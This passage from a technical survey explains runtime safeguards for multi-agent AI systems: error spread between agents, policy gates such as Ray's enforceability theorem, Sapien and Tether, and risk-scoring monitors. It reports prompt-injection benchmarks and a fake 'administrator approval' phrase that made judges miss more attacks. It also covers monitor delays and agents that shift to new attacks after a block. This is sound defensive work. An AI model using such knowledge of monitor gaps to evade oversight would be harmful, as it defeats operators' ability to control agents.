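| Sender reviews its own message | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Lineage gate, *Speed* | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
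| Lineage gate, *Balanced* | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Lineage gate, *Strict* | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |
| AGrail, which checks whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
| Rules about which agent may act next | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |

Tokens are the units of text that a model processes, and they largely determine its cost. AGrail and the rules about turns prevented many errors mainly by preventing the agents from finishing. They also look cheaper than they are, because the last two columns count only successful runs. With AGrail, a company would need about nine attempts for each usable result. *Strict* used nearly twice as many tokens as *Balanced* and improved results by only one or two percentage points. The extra cost might be justified for bank transfers but not for drafts. Some results were also worse than the averages suggest. In LangGraph, *Speed* kept only 58.3 per cent of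 results free of claims presented as company policy.

The group then removed parts of the gate to see which ones mattered. Without any defence, 2.2 per cent of results were free of the error. A version that detected bad claims but did not block them or send them back achieved 3.1 per cent, while using nearly five times as many tokens. Detection alone barely helped here because the claim had already reached other agents. The share of error-free results was 14.4 per cent without detection and 40 per cent without splitting messages into claims, with large differences between runs.

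The results depend on favourable conditions. The gate had access to a knowledge base that the researchers had built for it, whereas a company may have no reliable record of a new supplier's bank details. The attackers also did not adapt to the gate. The researchers' estimates suggest that the gate slowed the spread without reversing it. In LangGraph, *Strict* reduced *β* from 0.42 to 0.04 and the final share of affected agents from 80 to 4 per cent. But the estimated recovery rate, *δ*, fell from 0.08 to 0, although the gate was designed to raise it. *β · ρ(A)* therefore still exceeded *δ*, and according to the threshold the error would have kept spreading in a long enough job. This matters little for a job of a few rounds, but could matter for agents that share a memory for months.

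### Predicting spread from each agent's response

Yu and colleagues take a different approach, REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents), which measures how each agent reacts to an error and combines these measurements along the routes through the workflow. They run the same task twice, once normally and once with a planted error, and a language model scores how much each agent's input and output differ between the runs. They use these scores to estimate how errors from other agents enter an agent's input and how much of that input error reappears in its output.

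Suppose the research agent passes on 0.9 of an error and the payment agent passes on 0.8 of what it receives. The route through the notes file then contributes 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If the planner repeats the wrong number in its assignment and this route contributes another 0.1, the predicted total is 0.82. The real calculation uses tables instead of single numbers, because REPA tracks four types of error and one type can turn into another. REPA treats each round of a loop as a separate step, so every route is finite and the method needs no growth threshold. It can also handle the one-way chain, where the spectral radius fails.

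On a question-answering dataset, REPA was good at predicting which conditions would spread errors most. The rank correlation between predicted and measured spread was 0.83 to 0.85 for the three Qwen models, compared with 0.36 to 0.58 for the best method that ignored the workflow's structure. REPA was less good at predicting the amount of spread. Its average error was 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, only slightly better than the simpler method's 0.25 to 0.26. The measurements also have a weakness, because the model that scored the differences had received information about the planted error, though it was instructed not to treat that information as evidence.

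REPA needs a known error and a clean run for comparison, so an operator can't use it to catch a wrong account number while the agents are working. It is mainly useful for finding weak points beforehand or diagnosing a failure afterwards. In one test, Yu and colleagues disabled an agent and tried to identify it from the records. REPA succeeded in 77 per cent of cases. Choosing the agent whose output had changed most succeeded in 43 per cent, because the most visible damage often appears downstream of the fault.

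### Chains in which errors fade

Errors can decrease as agents revise each other's answers. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) asked chains of two or three models questions on subjects such as DNA and the Roman Empire, with each model revising the earlier answers. They scored the answers from 0 to 1 for *hallucination*, meaning plausible statements without factual support. In the chains of three, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last.

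Part of this improvement probably reflects which model went last. The experiment used GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B. LLaMA's average across all its answers matches the average for the third position to six decimal places, which implies that LLaMA always went third in the main experiment. GPT-5.3's averages likewise imply that it always went first. In a separate test that varied the order, the final scores were 0.263 and 0.271 with LLaMA last, and 0.326 and 0.338 with GPT-5.3 last. The scores with GPT-5.3 last are still lower (better) than the 0.418 it averaged in first position, so revision seems to help, but by less than the headline figures.

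Revision also removed correct information. Factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, and a single model that could retrieve documents was more accurate than the chain. Jamshidi and colleagues traced individual claims from one answer to the next and classified 35.2 per cent of the changes as corrections and 19.4 per cent as weakened errors. But 21.3 per cent of the claims were errors that survived unchanged, and 7.3 per cent were errors that became worse. Some of the remaining claims disappeared, which lowers a hallucination score without making the answer more informative.

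These findings are compatible with the near-total spread in the six frameworks, because the two studies measured different things. Jamshidi and colleagues averaged over many spontaneous errors in answers that each model was free to rewrite. Xie and colleagues followed one planted claim through workflows where later agents build on earlier work. A wrong account number is more like the planted claim, because the payment agent has no reason to rewrite it and usually lacks the general knowledge to notice the mistake.

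### From text answers to actions

In all three experiments, the researchers judged the information that agents produced. The tasks in the six frameworks involved tools, such as a calculator, a data file and Wikipedia, but the researchers checked whether the final result contained a planted claim and did not measure lasting damage to an outside system. Yu and colleagues leave tool-using workflows to future work. The results therefore need some adjustment before they apply to agents that move money or delete files.

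The model counts an agent as healthy again once it drops a false claim, even if it does so too late to prevent harm. If the payment agent drops the wrong number after the commit point, its share of the spread returns to zero, but the money has already gone. The average share of affected agents can be equally misleading, because it gives every agent the same weight. If one agent out of three is affected, that measure shows a small cascade, even when the affected agent is the payment agent and the loss is £18,000.

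A network below the threshold can still cause this loss. With the earlier values of 0.1 for *β* and 0.3 for *δ*, errors die out. But a payment agent that reads the wrong number once has a 10 per cent chance of adopting it in the next round, and it may need only one round to submit the transfer.

Acting on an error can also create records that seem to confirm it. After the payment, the manufacturer's ledger lists the wrong account number as the supplier's. An agent that looks up the supplier next month will find the number in an official record instead of a dubious notes file. If the lineage gate accepts the ledger as a source for verification, it may confirm the wrong number and then reject the correct one. But outside systems sometimes catch errors that agents would pass along. A bank that compares the account number with the holder's name could stop the transfer without knowing anything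 about the agents.

The general findings about hubs, shared inputs and the need to block errors seem likely to carry over because they depend on how information reaches an agent, but the percentages probably won't because they vary so much with the wording of the claim and the framework. Reid and colleagues recommend testing in stages, starting with simulations and gradually increasing exposure to real consequences. The manufacturer could begin by planting a wrong account number in a copy of its system that is disconnected from the bank and counting how often the payment agent tries to use it.

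## Rules a runtime gate can enforce exactly

A gate that compares an account number with last year's invoice checks a single tool call. Companies also want rules about what happens over time, such as a daily limit on transfers, a ban on sending anything after a customer withdraws access, or a requirement that every payment eventually receives a confirmation. A gate that keeps a record of the relevant earlier events can enforce the limit and the ban without error, but no amount of memory lets it enforce the confirmation requirement.

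### Violations that show in time

A *policy* is a set of permitted sequences of actions. For example, a daily limit of £20,000 permits every sequence in which no day's transfers total more than £20,000. A policy is a *safety property* if every violation can be established from a finite beginning of the sequence, whatever the agents do later. The daily limit is a safety property because £21,000 of transfers in one day breaks it regardless of what follows. "Every payment is eventually confirmed" is not a safety property, because a payment that has waited a month could still be confirmed tomorrow. A safety property need not concern danger, so a rule that file names must start with a capital letter also qualifies.

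Schneider proved in 2000 that a monitor that can only watch a program and stop it can enforce only safety properties. The monitor has to decide from what the program has done so far. If no finite number of steps is enough to reveal a violation, the monitor either stops a program that might still have complied or lets it keep running.

In 2005, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker studied a more powerful monitor, the *edit automaton*, which can hold actions back and release them later. It can enforce the confirmation rule by holding each payment until the confirmation arrives. The payment tool's queue in the invoice example could do this if "confirmation" means the finance manager's approval. If it means a receipt from the supplier, the queue would hold the money forever, because the supplier can't confirm a payment it hasn't received.

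### Why the boundary is exact

These results are about ordinary programs. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, asks what a gate can do when an agent's actions are irreversible. The argument has four premises:

1. The gate decides on each proposed action before it commits, and can allow it, block it or substitute another action. It can't take anything back afterwards.
2. It decides from the effects that have already committed, the proposed action and a fixed list of facts that it can look up and that are always correct, such as whether an address is on the approved list.
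3. The gate is *sound*, which means that the committed actions never break the policy, whatever the agents propose.
4. The gate is *transparent*, which means that if the agents propose a permitted sequence, every action goes through unchanged and without waiting for later ones.

Without the fourth premise, a gate could satisfy almost any rule by blocking everything.

Now suppose such a gate enforces a policy that is not a safety property. Then there is a forbidden sequence whose every finite beginning could still continue as a permitted one. Suppose the agents propose this sequence one action at a time. At each step, the gate has the same information as it would have in some permitted sequence, so transparency requires it to allow the action. The gate therefore allows the whole forbidden sequence, which contradicts soundness. So the gate can enforce only safety properties.

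The converse is proved by constructing a gate. If a policy is a safety property and the gate can store enough information to tell whether a history is still permitted, it updates its memory after each action and blocks exactly those actions that would make a violation final. The gate is sound because it allows only permitted histories, and transparent because a permitted sequence contains no action that it would block. A gate of this kind therefore enforces exactly the safety policies whose state it can track. Ray also shows that a gate can't enforce any more policies by substituting actions or deciding at random.

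The confirmation rule, for example, permits a payment followed by a confirmation, so a transparent gate must let the payment through. If the confirmation never arrives, the money has already gone. Ray attributes the edit automaton's advantage to its ability to delay actions. Irreversibility is supposed to remove that ability, but strictly the fourth premise does, since the payment tool's queue can hold even an irreversible transfer until its commit point.

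A company that can't hold payments can choose a similar rule that is a safety property, such as "no new payment while an earlier one is unconfirmed". The gate then only has to remember whether a confirmation is outstanding, and at most one payment can remain unconfirmed. A deadline such as "confirmed within 24 hours" helps less. Its violations can be detected in finite time, but the gate can't block them because a missing confirmation is not an action.

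Ray, the sole author, proved the theorem but did not test it in a working system. The theorem also depends on correct facts. A gate can easily look up whether a recipient is on a list, but a classifier sometimes misjudges whether an e-mail contains personal data. Ray treats such judgements separately with statistical methods.

### A daily cap and a revocation

One of Ray's examples limits the total that an agent may send to each recipient in a day. The gate keeps a separate counter for every combination of recipient and day. It allows a transfer of *v* pounds to recipient *k* on day *w* only if

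*spent(k, w) + v ≤ c*

where *c* is the cap, and then adds *v* to the counter. With a cap of £20,000, this works as follows:

| Proposed transfer | Counter before | Decision | Counter after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, £5,000 to the supplier | £0 | Allow | £5,000 |
| Monday, £18,000 to the supplier | £5,000 | Block | £5,000 |
| Monday, £15,000 to the supplier | £5,000 | Allow | £20,000 |
| Tuesday, £18,000 to the supplier | £0 | Allow | £18,000 |
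| Tuesday, £18,000 to the wrong account | £0 | Allow | £18,000 |

The date must come from a clock that the agents can't change. Each new day starts a new counter, so the gate never has to reset one. In the last row, the gate enforces the cap correctly, but the manufacturer still loses its money because an account that nobody has paid before has its full allowance.

The rule "send nothing after the user revokes access" needs even less memory. A revocation sets a flag, and the gate blocks every later message or transfer. In the invoice example, however, a gate on the tool call would decide at 10:04, while the transfer commits at 10:10, so a revocation at 10:07 would come too late for the gate to block the payment. The theorem treats permission and commitment as simultaneous, so the payment tool would have to check the flag again just before it sends the queue to the bank.

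### Two agents under one cap

Suppose the manufacturer adds a second payment agent for foreign suppliers. Each agent has its own gate, which limits it to £20,000 a day, and the finance department wants their combined payments to stay below £30,000. If one pays £18,000 and the other £15,000, each stays within its own limit, but the total is £33,000.

Neither gate can detect this from its own agent's history, so the two need a shared counter. Ray's theorem covers a common cap provided that a single gate sees all the transfers in one definite order. Two gates working at the same time don't guarantee such an order:

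| Step | First gate | Second gate | Shared counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads £0 | | £0 |
| 2 | | Reads £0 | £0 |
| 3 | Allows £18,000 | | £0 |
| 4 | | Allows £15,000 | £0 |
| 5 | Writes £18,000 | | £18,000 |
| 6 | | Writes £15,000 | £15,000 |

Both gates have applied the rule correctly to the number they read, but £33,000 leaves the company and the counter shows only £15,000. The gates would therefore allow another £15,000 that day.

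One repair is to make reading, comparing and adding a single indivisible step in a central ledger. The counter then already stands at £18,000 when the second request is checked, so the ledger rejects it. The ledger blocks only transfers that would break the common cap, so the arrangement is both sound and transparent. But every transfer has to wait for the ledger. If a check takes 20 milliseconds and the ledger handles one at a time, it can process at most 50 transfers a second, and the last of ten simultaneous requests waits 200 milliseconds. If the ledger is unreachable, payments have to stop. The delay would hardly matter to a company paying invoices, but it would be a problem for an advertising system whose agents place thousands of small bids a second.

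The manufacturer could also divide the cap in advance, allowing the first agent £18,000 and the second £12,000. Each gate checks its own share locally, without extra delay, and the total can't exceed £30,000. But the second gate blocks the £15,000 transfer even on a day when the first agent has paid nothing, so the gates are sound but not transparent. The gates can reduce this problem by lending each other unused allowance, as long as the lender lowers its share before the borrower raises its own. If one transfer in 50 needs a loan that takes 100 milliseconds, the average delay is 2 milliseconds per transfer.

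Revocation needs an agreed order as well. If it reaches one gate at 10:07:00 and the other at 10:07:02, the second agent can keep sending for two more seconds. The company could require each gate to renew its permission every five seconds and to block everything if the renewal fails. Sending would then stop within five seconds of a revocation, even if the message to a gate gets lost.

### What policy engines do in tests

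*AgentSpec*, by Wang, Poskitt and Sun, is an early policy engine for agents based on language models. Developers write rules in a small language, and the engine checks them while the agent runs. Later engines differ mainly in how much information they retain and in who writes the rules.

Even very simple rules can be valuable. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, studied a simulated airline whose booking tools carry out any well-formed request, including cancellations that the airline's policy forbids. In 78 per cent of the failures they observed with a small model, gpt-4o-mini, the database ended up wrong although no tool had reported an error. They added four checks that read the database before each change:

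- Is the booking eligible for cancellation?
- Does the baggage change follow the allowance?
- Does the request leave the number of passengers unchanged?
- Has the agent read the record that it wants to edit?

If a check failed, the agent received the reason and could try something else. Across 50 tasks with five attempts each, the success rate rose from 29.6 to 42.0 per cent. Repeating the test with 15 new attempts per task gave almost the same gain, from 30.8 to 43.1 per cent. The improvement came mostly in tasks where a check blocked something, as one would expect if the checks caused it. A newer model, gpt-5.2, improved from 61.2 to 71.6 per cent, but Reddy and colleagues did not repeat that test.

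The checks varied widely in quality. The one for cancellations accounted for nearly all of the gain and was right all 161 times it blocked something. Another was right only 5 per cent of the time. The checks also added little in a simulated shop whose tools already refused forbidden requests. If a check crashed, the software let the action through, which avoids needless interruptions but means the system as a whole doesn't enforce the rules exactly.

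The airline's rules are the same for every customer. A general-purpose assistant needs different rules for each task, since sending money is right when the user asks for a refund and wrong when the user asks for a summary of the inbox. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write a new policy for every request. The model reads only the request and the tools' documentation, so a forged web page can't influence the rules. The policy describes the permitted sequences of calls and can refer to earlier results. For "Pay my Acme invoice", the agent must first list the invoices, and may then pay only Acme and only an amount on the list. If the request depends on a document, such as a to-do list, the model leaves a gap in the policy and fills it once the agent has fetched the document.

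In the invoice example, Sapien blocks the transfer if the policy requires the account number to match the supplier's entry in the ledger. If the number only has to match something the payment agent has read, the wrong number from the notes file passes.

Tiffany and colleagues tested a worst case in which an attacker fully controlled the agent. They looked for any sequence of calls that the policy permitted and that achieved the attacker's goal. For comparison, they used a list of permitted tools for each task.

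| Benchmark | Attacks blocked by a list of tools | Attacks blocked by Sapien |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (short tasks, four models) | 83–87% | 93–95% |
| Toolathlon (long tasks, one model) | 32% | 65% |

The difference is larger on Toolathlon because the attacks there misuse tools that the task requires. Agents under Sapien completed nearly as many tasks as agents without a policy. The fixed checks took less than a millisecond per step. But writing a policy for a Toolathlon task took 148 seconds on average, and the mean task duration rose from 548 to 679 seconds.

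*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) addresses agents that run shell commands, whose text may reveal little about their effects. Tether runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, holds back its network requests and records what it reads and writes. It makes the changes permanent only if the policy allows them. Every file carries a label, such as "public" or "sensitive", that follows the data, even through intermediate copies. For example, an agent can upload a public report. If it then copies a sensitive inventory into the report, the report becomes sensitive, and Tether blocks the same upload command.

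Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope and wrongly stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7 per cent). On the same runs, Auto Mode in Anthropic's Claude Code, a monitor based on a language model, caught 91.6 per cent of the attacks and wrongly stopped 9.7 per cent of the harmless runs. Sistla and colleagues refined Tether's policy on runs from the benchmarks, so it may do less well on new tasks. They also left out runs with background processes or database operations, which Tether can block entirely but can't yet follow in detail.

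Sistla and colleagues used a proof checker to show that the policy has seven properties, including that secret data never leaves the machine. The proofs don't cover the step in which Tether produces its description of what a command did. In early tests by an adversarial agent, 40 per cent of attacks got through because of gaps in that step, such as failing to track alternative names for the same file. After two rounds of repairs, no attacks got through.

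### Rules written by people and by models

*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) combines the two. A language model proposes rules, and a solver (a program that searches for cases meeting a set of logical conditions) looks for any case in which the rules would allow something they should not. If it finds one, the model revises the rules, and people review the result. At runtime, the software condenses each proposed call into a short record and decides by applying the fixed rules to it. A language model still fills in some of the record's entries, such as where an argument came from, so an error there can cause a wrong decision even if the rules are sound.

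On AgentDojo, ActGov reduced the share of successful attacks from between 3 and 7 per cent to zero for four models, while the share of completed tasks fell by 4 to 14 percentage points. AgentDyn, a benchmark with less predictable tasks, shows how much the origin of the rules matters. These are the results with the model DeepSeek-v4-pro as the agent:

| Rules | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
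|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 8.6% |
| Proposed by GPT-5.5, with human review | 60.0% | 0.7% |
| Fully automatic, proposed by DeepSeek-v4-pro | 53.3% | 0.7% |
| Fully automatic, proposed by two other models | 28.3% and 31.7% | 0.7% or less |
| Developed on AgentDojo instead | 10.0% | 0% |

The reviewed rules did best, but Zhang and colleagues also gave them ten rounds of revision instead of five and twice as much training data, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of human review. The last row is the more important warning, because the rules stopped every attack on unfamiliar tasks by blocking nearly all the work.

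The airline check that was right 5 per cent of the time shows that people make mistakes too. They are also slow, and Sistla and colleagues report that practical policies for SELinux, an access control system for Linux, took about five years to develop. A model can write rules for a single task in minutes, but it has to guess at details. In one of Sapien's policies, a misnamed parameter left the real one unrestricted. In another case, the policy required "London Luxury Hotel" where the database had "London Luxury".

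A solver can catch some of these errors, such as contradictions, before the rules take effect, but it can't detect that the finance department typed £20,000 instead of £2,000. Ray proves that no program can always determine whether a rule can ever block anything if the rule language includes two counters that can rise and fall and that rules can test for zero. A program can always determine this if counters only rise and rules compare them only with fixed numbers, which is enough for caps and revocation. If refunds restore an agent's allowance, the counters can also fall and the manufacturer may lose this automatic check, although the gate can still enforce the cap.

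For the manufacturer, it makes sense for people to write the few limits that always apply, such as caps and revocation, and for a model to write the rules for individual tasks. The gate should require every action to satisfy both. Tether's policy language supports this arrangement. Its proofs show that no added rule can override a required one, so an overly generous policy from the model can't raise the daily cap.

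### Harm made of permitted steps

An agent that is permitted to read a confidential database and to e-mail people outside the company could leak the data by doing one after the other. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) use this example in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* to argue that permissions for individual actions are not enough. They also describe a bank whose advisory and trading agents must not share certain information. The advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then delegates a task to the trading agent. The trading agent's reply may contain information that the advisory agent should not hold together with the deal data, although neither agent broke a rule of its own.

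Kaptein and colleagues propose judging each action in light of the whole path that led to it. Their policies estimate the probability of a violation from which agent is acting, what has happened so far, the proposed next step and the state of the organisation. They present this as a framework, without experiments, and the lead author is affiliated with a company, Kyvvu. But the basic idea agrees with the definition of a policy as a set of sequences, and Ray's gate already consults the history. The objection is therefore strongest against engines that judge each call in isolation, which according to Sistla and colleagues include AgentSpec. Such an engine would miss a planner that splits the £18,000 to avoid approval, whereas a gate that tracks the total paid on each invoice would stop the second transfer.

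Labels like Tether's record a path compactly. In the invoice example, the research agent reads an unverified web page, so the notes file it writes is labelled "unverified", and so is the payment agent once it reads the file. A rule that forbids transfers based on unverified information would block the £18,000 transfer. It would also block every other transfer this payment agent attempts, including correct ones, because Tether can't determine which of the information it has read an agent is using. The manufacturer would need a way to remove the label, for instance after an employee has phoned the supplier. Security engineers call this endorsement, and Tether's current version doesn't include it. Sapien and Tether were both tested on single agents, so there is little evidence on how well labels work when several agents share files.

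A gate cannot detect some harms even when it has a record of the full path. If the manufacturer forbids its agent to let a confidential price influence its e-mails, detecting a violation would require comparing each e-mail with what the agent would have written had the price been different, and no single history contains that. Other harms depend on meaning, as did more than 80 per cent of the attacks that Sapien's policies failed to rule out. In one attack scenario, an agent compiles feedback on job candidates and changes a rejection into a "strong hire". It reads the right documents and writes to the right file, so the sequence of calls looks the same as for an honest summary.

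## Deciding that behaviour is unexpected

Exact rules cannot catch every harm. For example, the agent that changed a rejection into a "strong hire" broke none. Companies therefore also use detectors, which estimate whether an action is suspect and can trigger a block or a halt. In Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, an executive at the security company Mitiga argues that the hard part of using a kill switch is knowing which agent to stop in time.

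### What "unexpected" can mean

Behaviour can be unexpected because it breaks a rule, is unusual for the agent, or isn't what the user wanted, none of which is the same as being harmful.

| Sense | Harmless, but unexpected | Harmful, but not unexpected |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks a rule | The payment agent tries to pay a genuine £21,000 invoice, which exceeds the £20,000 daily limit | The agent pays £18,000 to the wrong account, within the limit |
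| Departs from the agent's usual behaviour | The agent makes 40 payments in a day instead of 10 because the finance department is clearing a backlog | The agent has overpaid one supplier by £200 every month since its first day |
| Departs from what the user wanted | The manager wanted an invoice paid on Friday, and the agent pays it on Thursday at no extra cost | A forged letter persuades the manager to request a payment to a fraudster, and the agent makes it |

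A detector needs different information for each sense of "unexpected". To detect unusual behaviour, it needs a record of normal behaviour that doesn't already contain the fault. To judge whether an action is what the user wanted, it needs the request and some way of relating the request to the action. The £18,000 transfer isn't what the manager wanted because the account isn't the supplier's, but a detector can't establish that from the request "pay the supplier" alone.

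JevAct, the system in *Think Before You Act* (2026), checks for rule violations and departures from the user's wishes before an agent changes a record. Ordinary code checks dates and amounts, while a separate model answers questions such as whether the user requested the action. A "no" counts only if the model gives "yes" a probability of 5 per cent or less. Another check flags agents that give up and hand the user over to a person too early. In offline tests on airline tasks, it flagged 26 per cent of the hand-offs in runs that had otherwise succeeded, so the researchers switched it off for those tasks.

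### Misses, false blocks and rare harm

The *miss rate* is the share of harmful actions that a detector lets through. The *false-block rate* is the share of harmless actions that it blocks, or wrongly flags if it only raises alerts. Most detectors give each action a score, and the company chooses a threshold above which to act. Suppose a judge (a model that rates actions for risk) gives these scores:

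| Score | Share of harmful actions | Share of harmless actions |
|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 1% |
| Medium | 30% | 9% |
| Low | 10% | 90% |

Blocking only high scores gives a miss rate of 40 per cent and a false-block rate of 1 per cent. Blocking medium scores as well reduces misses to 10 per cent but raises false blocks to 10 per cent.

These rates don't show what share of alerts will be correct, because that also depends on how common harm is. A better detector might miss 10 per cent of harmful actions and wrongly flag 1 per cent of harmless ones. If a company's agents perform 10,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful, the detector will flag 9 of those 10 and about 100 of the 9,990 harmless ones, so only about one alert in twelve will be correct. If 1,000 of the actions were harmful, the same detector would produce 900 correct alerts and 90 false ones.

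Suppose the company has 200 agents working around the clock, and a person needs 15 minutes to investigate each alert. If each alert halts one agent, staff spend about 27 hours a day investigating the 109 alerts, and the agents lose about half a per cent of their working time to false alerts. If each alert halts every agent, the whole system runs for an average of about 13 minutes between 15-minute halts, so a day's work takes more than two days. One harmful action in ten gets through either way. Reviewers can also misunderstand a correct alert, as happened in July 2026.

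Whether to act on an alert depends on the costs as well as the odds. If *p* is the probability that an action is harmful, *L* the loss it would cause and *c* the cost of an unnecessary intervention, intervening is worthwhile when

*p · L > (1 − p) · c*

If the possible loss is £18,000 and holding one payment costs £20, the company should hold any payment with a *p* above about 0.1 per cent. An alert with a one-in-twelve chance of being right easily justifies holding a payment, but it doesn't justify halting all the agents at a cost of £5,000 unless the fault could spread and cause further losses.

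### The limits of a better judge

No rule based only on the scores in the table can achieve a miss rate of 10 per cent with fewer than 10 per cent false blocks. Ray applies a classical result by Neyman and Pearson to show that any evidence has a limit of this kind. The best rule uses the ratio of the evidence's probability under harmful actions to its probability under harmless ones. In the table, this ratio is 60 for a high score, 3.3 for a medium score and 0.11 for a low one. The rule blocks from the highest ratio downwards, choosing at random at the boundary if necessary. A wrapper (software that asks the judge again, averages its answers or adds a vote) can't improve on this rule if it has only the same information.

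The limit depends on the available information, so a better judge may still make better use of the same message. New information can also lower the limit. Ray tested this with 123 pairs of identical tool calls, where the instruction came from the user in one case and from untrusted tool output in the other. A judge given only the call would score 50 per cent, no better than chance. With the context, a model with 7 billion parameters rated the unauthorised call as riskier 96.7 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. The figure was 56.1 per cent for a model with 3 billion parameters and 50 per cent for one with half a billion. A record of who wrote each entry in the notes file is therefore useful only if the judge can interpret it.

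Ray also compared 23 judges on 132 instructions from the AgentDojo benchmark, 35 of which were attackers' goals. Each judge was scored by its AUC, the probability that it rates a random harmful item above a random harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect judge scores 1. The judges ranged from 0.660 to 0.858, and larger models weren't consistently better. None was significantly better than Gemma-2-9B, a fairly small model that scored 0.813, though the test could typically detect only differences of about 0.10 or more. The judges also saw the instructions without the history of the run, so these figures may understate how well they could do in a real system.

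### A guarantee that blocks everything

A company may want a promise that at most 5 per cent of harmful actions get through. *Conformal calibration* can provide one without assumptions about how the scores are distributed:

1. Collect *n* known harmful actions and sort them by the judge's score, lowest first.
2. Calculate *k = (n + 1) · δ / H*, rounded down, where *δ* is the permitted risk for a whole job and *H* is its number of steps.
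3. Use the *k*-th score as the threshold and block every action that scores at least as high.

With 17 examples, a 5 per cent target and one step, *k* is 18 × 0.05 = 0.9, which rounds down to 0. There is no 0th score, so the method keeps its promise only by blocking every action, including the harmless ones. This happened with all 23 judges at the 5 per cent target. At 10 per cent, Gemma-2-9B missed only 1 per cent of the harmful items but blocked 78 per cent of the harmless ones.

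For a 5 per cent target to yield a real threshold, a one-step job needs at least 19 harmful examples and a 20-step job needs at least 399. Calibrating on complete jobs removes this penalty for length, provided the recorded jobs are representative of future ones.

The guarantee also holds only on average over the calibration data and future cases, and only if future harmful actions resemble the examples. Attackers can break that second condition. Ray added a short phrase claiming administrator approval to each harmful item and kept the threshold fixed. The miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the eleven judges tested. Gemma-2-9B's rose from 22.9 to 80 per cent.

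### What agents do after a block

Companies often test a detector on recorded runs without letting it block anything. Ray proves that these tests can't always predict how well the detector will perform once it can block actions. For example, two agents might behave identically when nothing is blocked, but when the detector blocks their first action, one ends the job and the other tries a new harmful action. Their records from runs without blocking are the same, so no analysis of those records can tell the agents apart.

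Ray then ran an agent on 949 AgentDojo tasks containing planted attacks, with and without a gate on its tool calls. The two judges differed in both size and threshold:

| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 (4.7%) | 25.4% |
| Judge with 7 billion parameters | 12% | 30 (3.2%) | 24.3% |
| Judge with 3 billion parameters | 78% | 4 (0.4%) | 18.0% |

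The smaller judge stopped most attacks by blocking most calls. In the office tasks, where no attack succeeded even without a gate, it blocked 85 per cent of calls and reduced the share of tasks completed from 26.4 to 16.3 per cent. The larger judge's effect on attacks was not statistically significant. Gemma-2-9B did no better, despite its good score on the static test. At its strictest setting, Gemma-2-9B blocked 35 per cent of calls in the banking tasks but reduced successful attacks only from 12 to 9.

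Some attacks succeeded only when a gate was active. When Ray repeated 389 of the tasks, the smaller judge prevented 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 5 others succeeded only with it. The larger judge prevented 29, but 22 others succeeded only with it. Ray concludes that blocking diverted the agent into different attacks. Some of these cases may be due to chance, since successful attacks without a gate also fell from 45 to 38 between two runs of the same tasks.

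A block can also improve an agent's next attempt if it comes with an explanation. JevAct discards a flagged action and sends the agent an explanation of the problem. With JevAct, the share of telephone-support tasks that agents solved in all three attempts rose by an average of 16.9 percentage points across eight models. Results on airline tasks were mixed. After a limited number of revisions, JevAct lets the next proposal through unchecked, so a harmful action can still take effect.

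### Detection that comes too late

A correct alert can still fail to prevent harm if it arrives too late. If an agent commits *r* effects per second, the number of effects between the first harmful action and the stop is approximately

*N = r · (time to detect + time to decide + time to stop)*

Suppose an agent commits one effect every two seconds. A monitor takes 30 seconds to flag the agent, an operator takes five minutes to decide, and the stop takes 10 seconds to work. By then the agent has committed about 170 effects. An automatic stop would skip the operator's five minutes and reduce this to about 20. One faulty agent commits 150 effects in five minutes, but if the fault spreads and the number of faulty agents doubles every minute, together they commit 930.

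Waiting for more evidence reduces false alerts but delays detection. If a harmless action looks suspicious 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others, three harmless actions in a row will all look suspicious only once in a million. But a monitor that waits for three suspicious actions lets all three commit.

Holding each action until it has been checked avoids this delay for every harm the check catches, but it slows the job. Monitoring the agent while it works doesn't slow it and can use the results of its actions, but lets *N* effects through. It makes sense to put a quick check before actions that are hard to reverse and to run slower analysis alongside the rest.

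Real monitoring can be much slower than in the example. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that a monitor for OpenAI's internal coding agents reviewed their tool use and reasoning within 30 minutes of completion. During that delay, an agent that had started its next task could commit up to 900 more effects at a rate of one every two seconds. OpenAI said that a shorter delay might eventually allow checks before actions. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, describe an agent at Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it.

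### Patterns across agents

Suppose ten payment agents each send £2,900 to the same account, which nobody had paid before this week. Each payment is normal for its agent, so ten separate monitors would raise no alert. A monitor that combines their records could detect that all ten had started paying the same unfamiliar account. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) warns that such patterns can be missed when each agent has its own monitoring system and its own record of normal behaviour. Combined records can also reveal two agents repeatedly handing the same task back and forth, or a web page influencing a payment through several intermediaries.

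Checking for coordination between agents can also produce false alerts. For example, ten agents may pay the same new account because the company has changed landlords. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists distinguishing abnormal coordination from ordinary specialisation as an open problem.

*Skynet* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) checks a whole workflow for unexpected behaviour. It turns the records of a run into a graph whose points are steps and whose links show delegation, messages and data flow. It is trained only on normal runs and slightly altered copies of them in which, for example, an agent acts outside its role or takes data from an unusual source. It sorts the normal runs into 150 groups and flags any new run that is too far from all of them. With a single group instead, it caught roughly a third fewer faults,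 presumably because normal work takes many forms.

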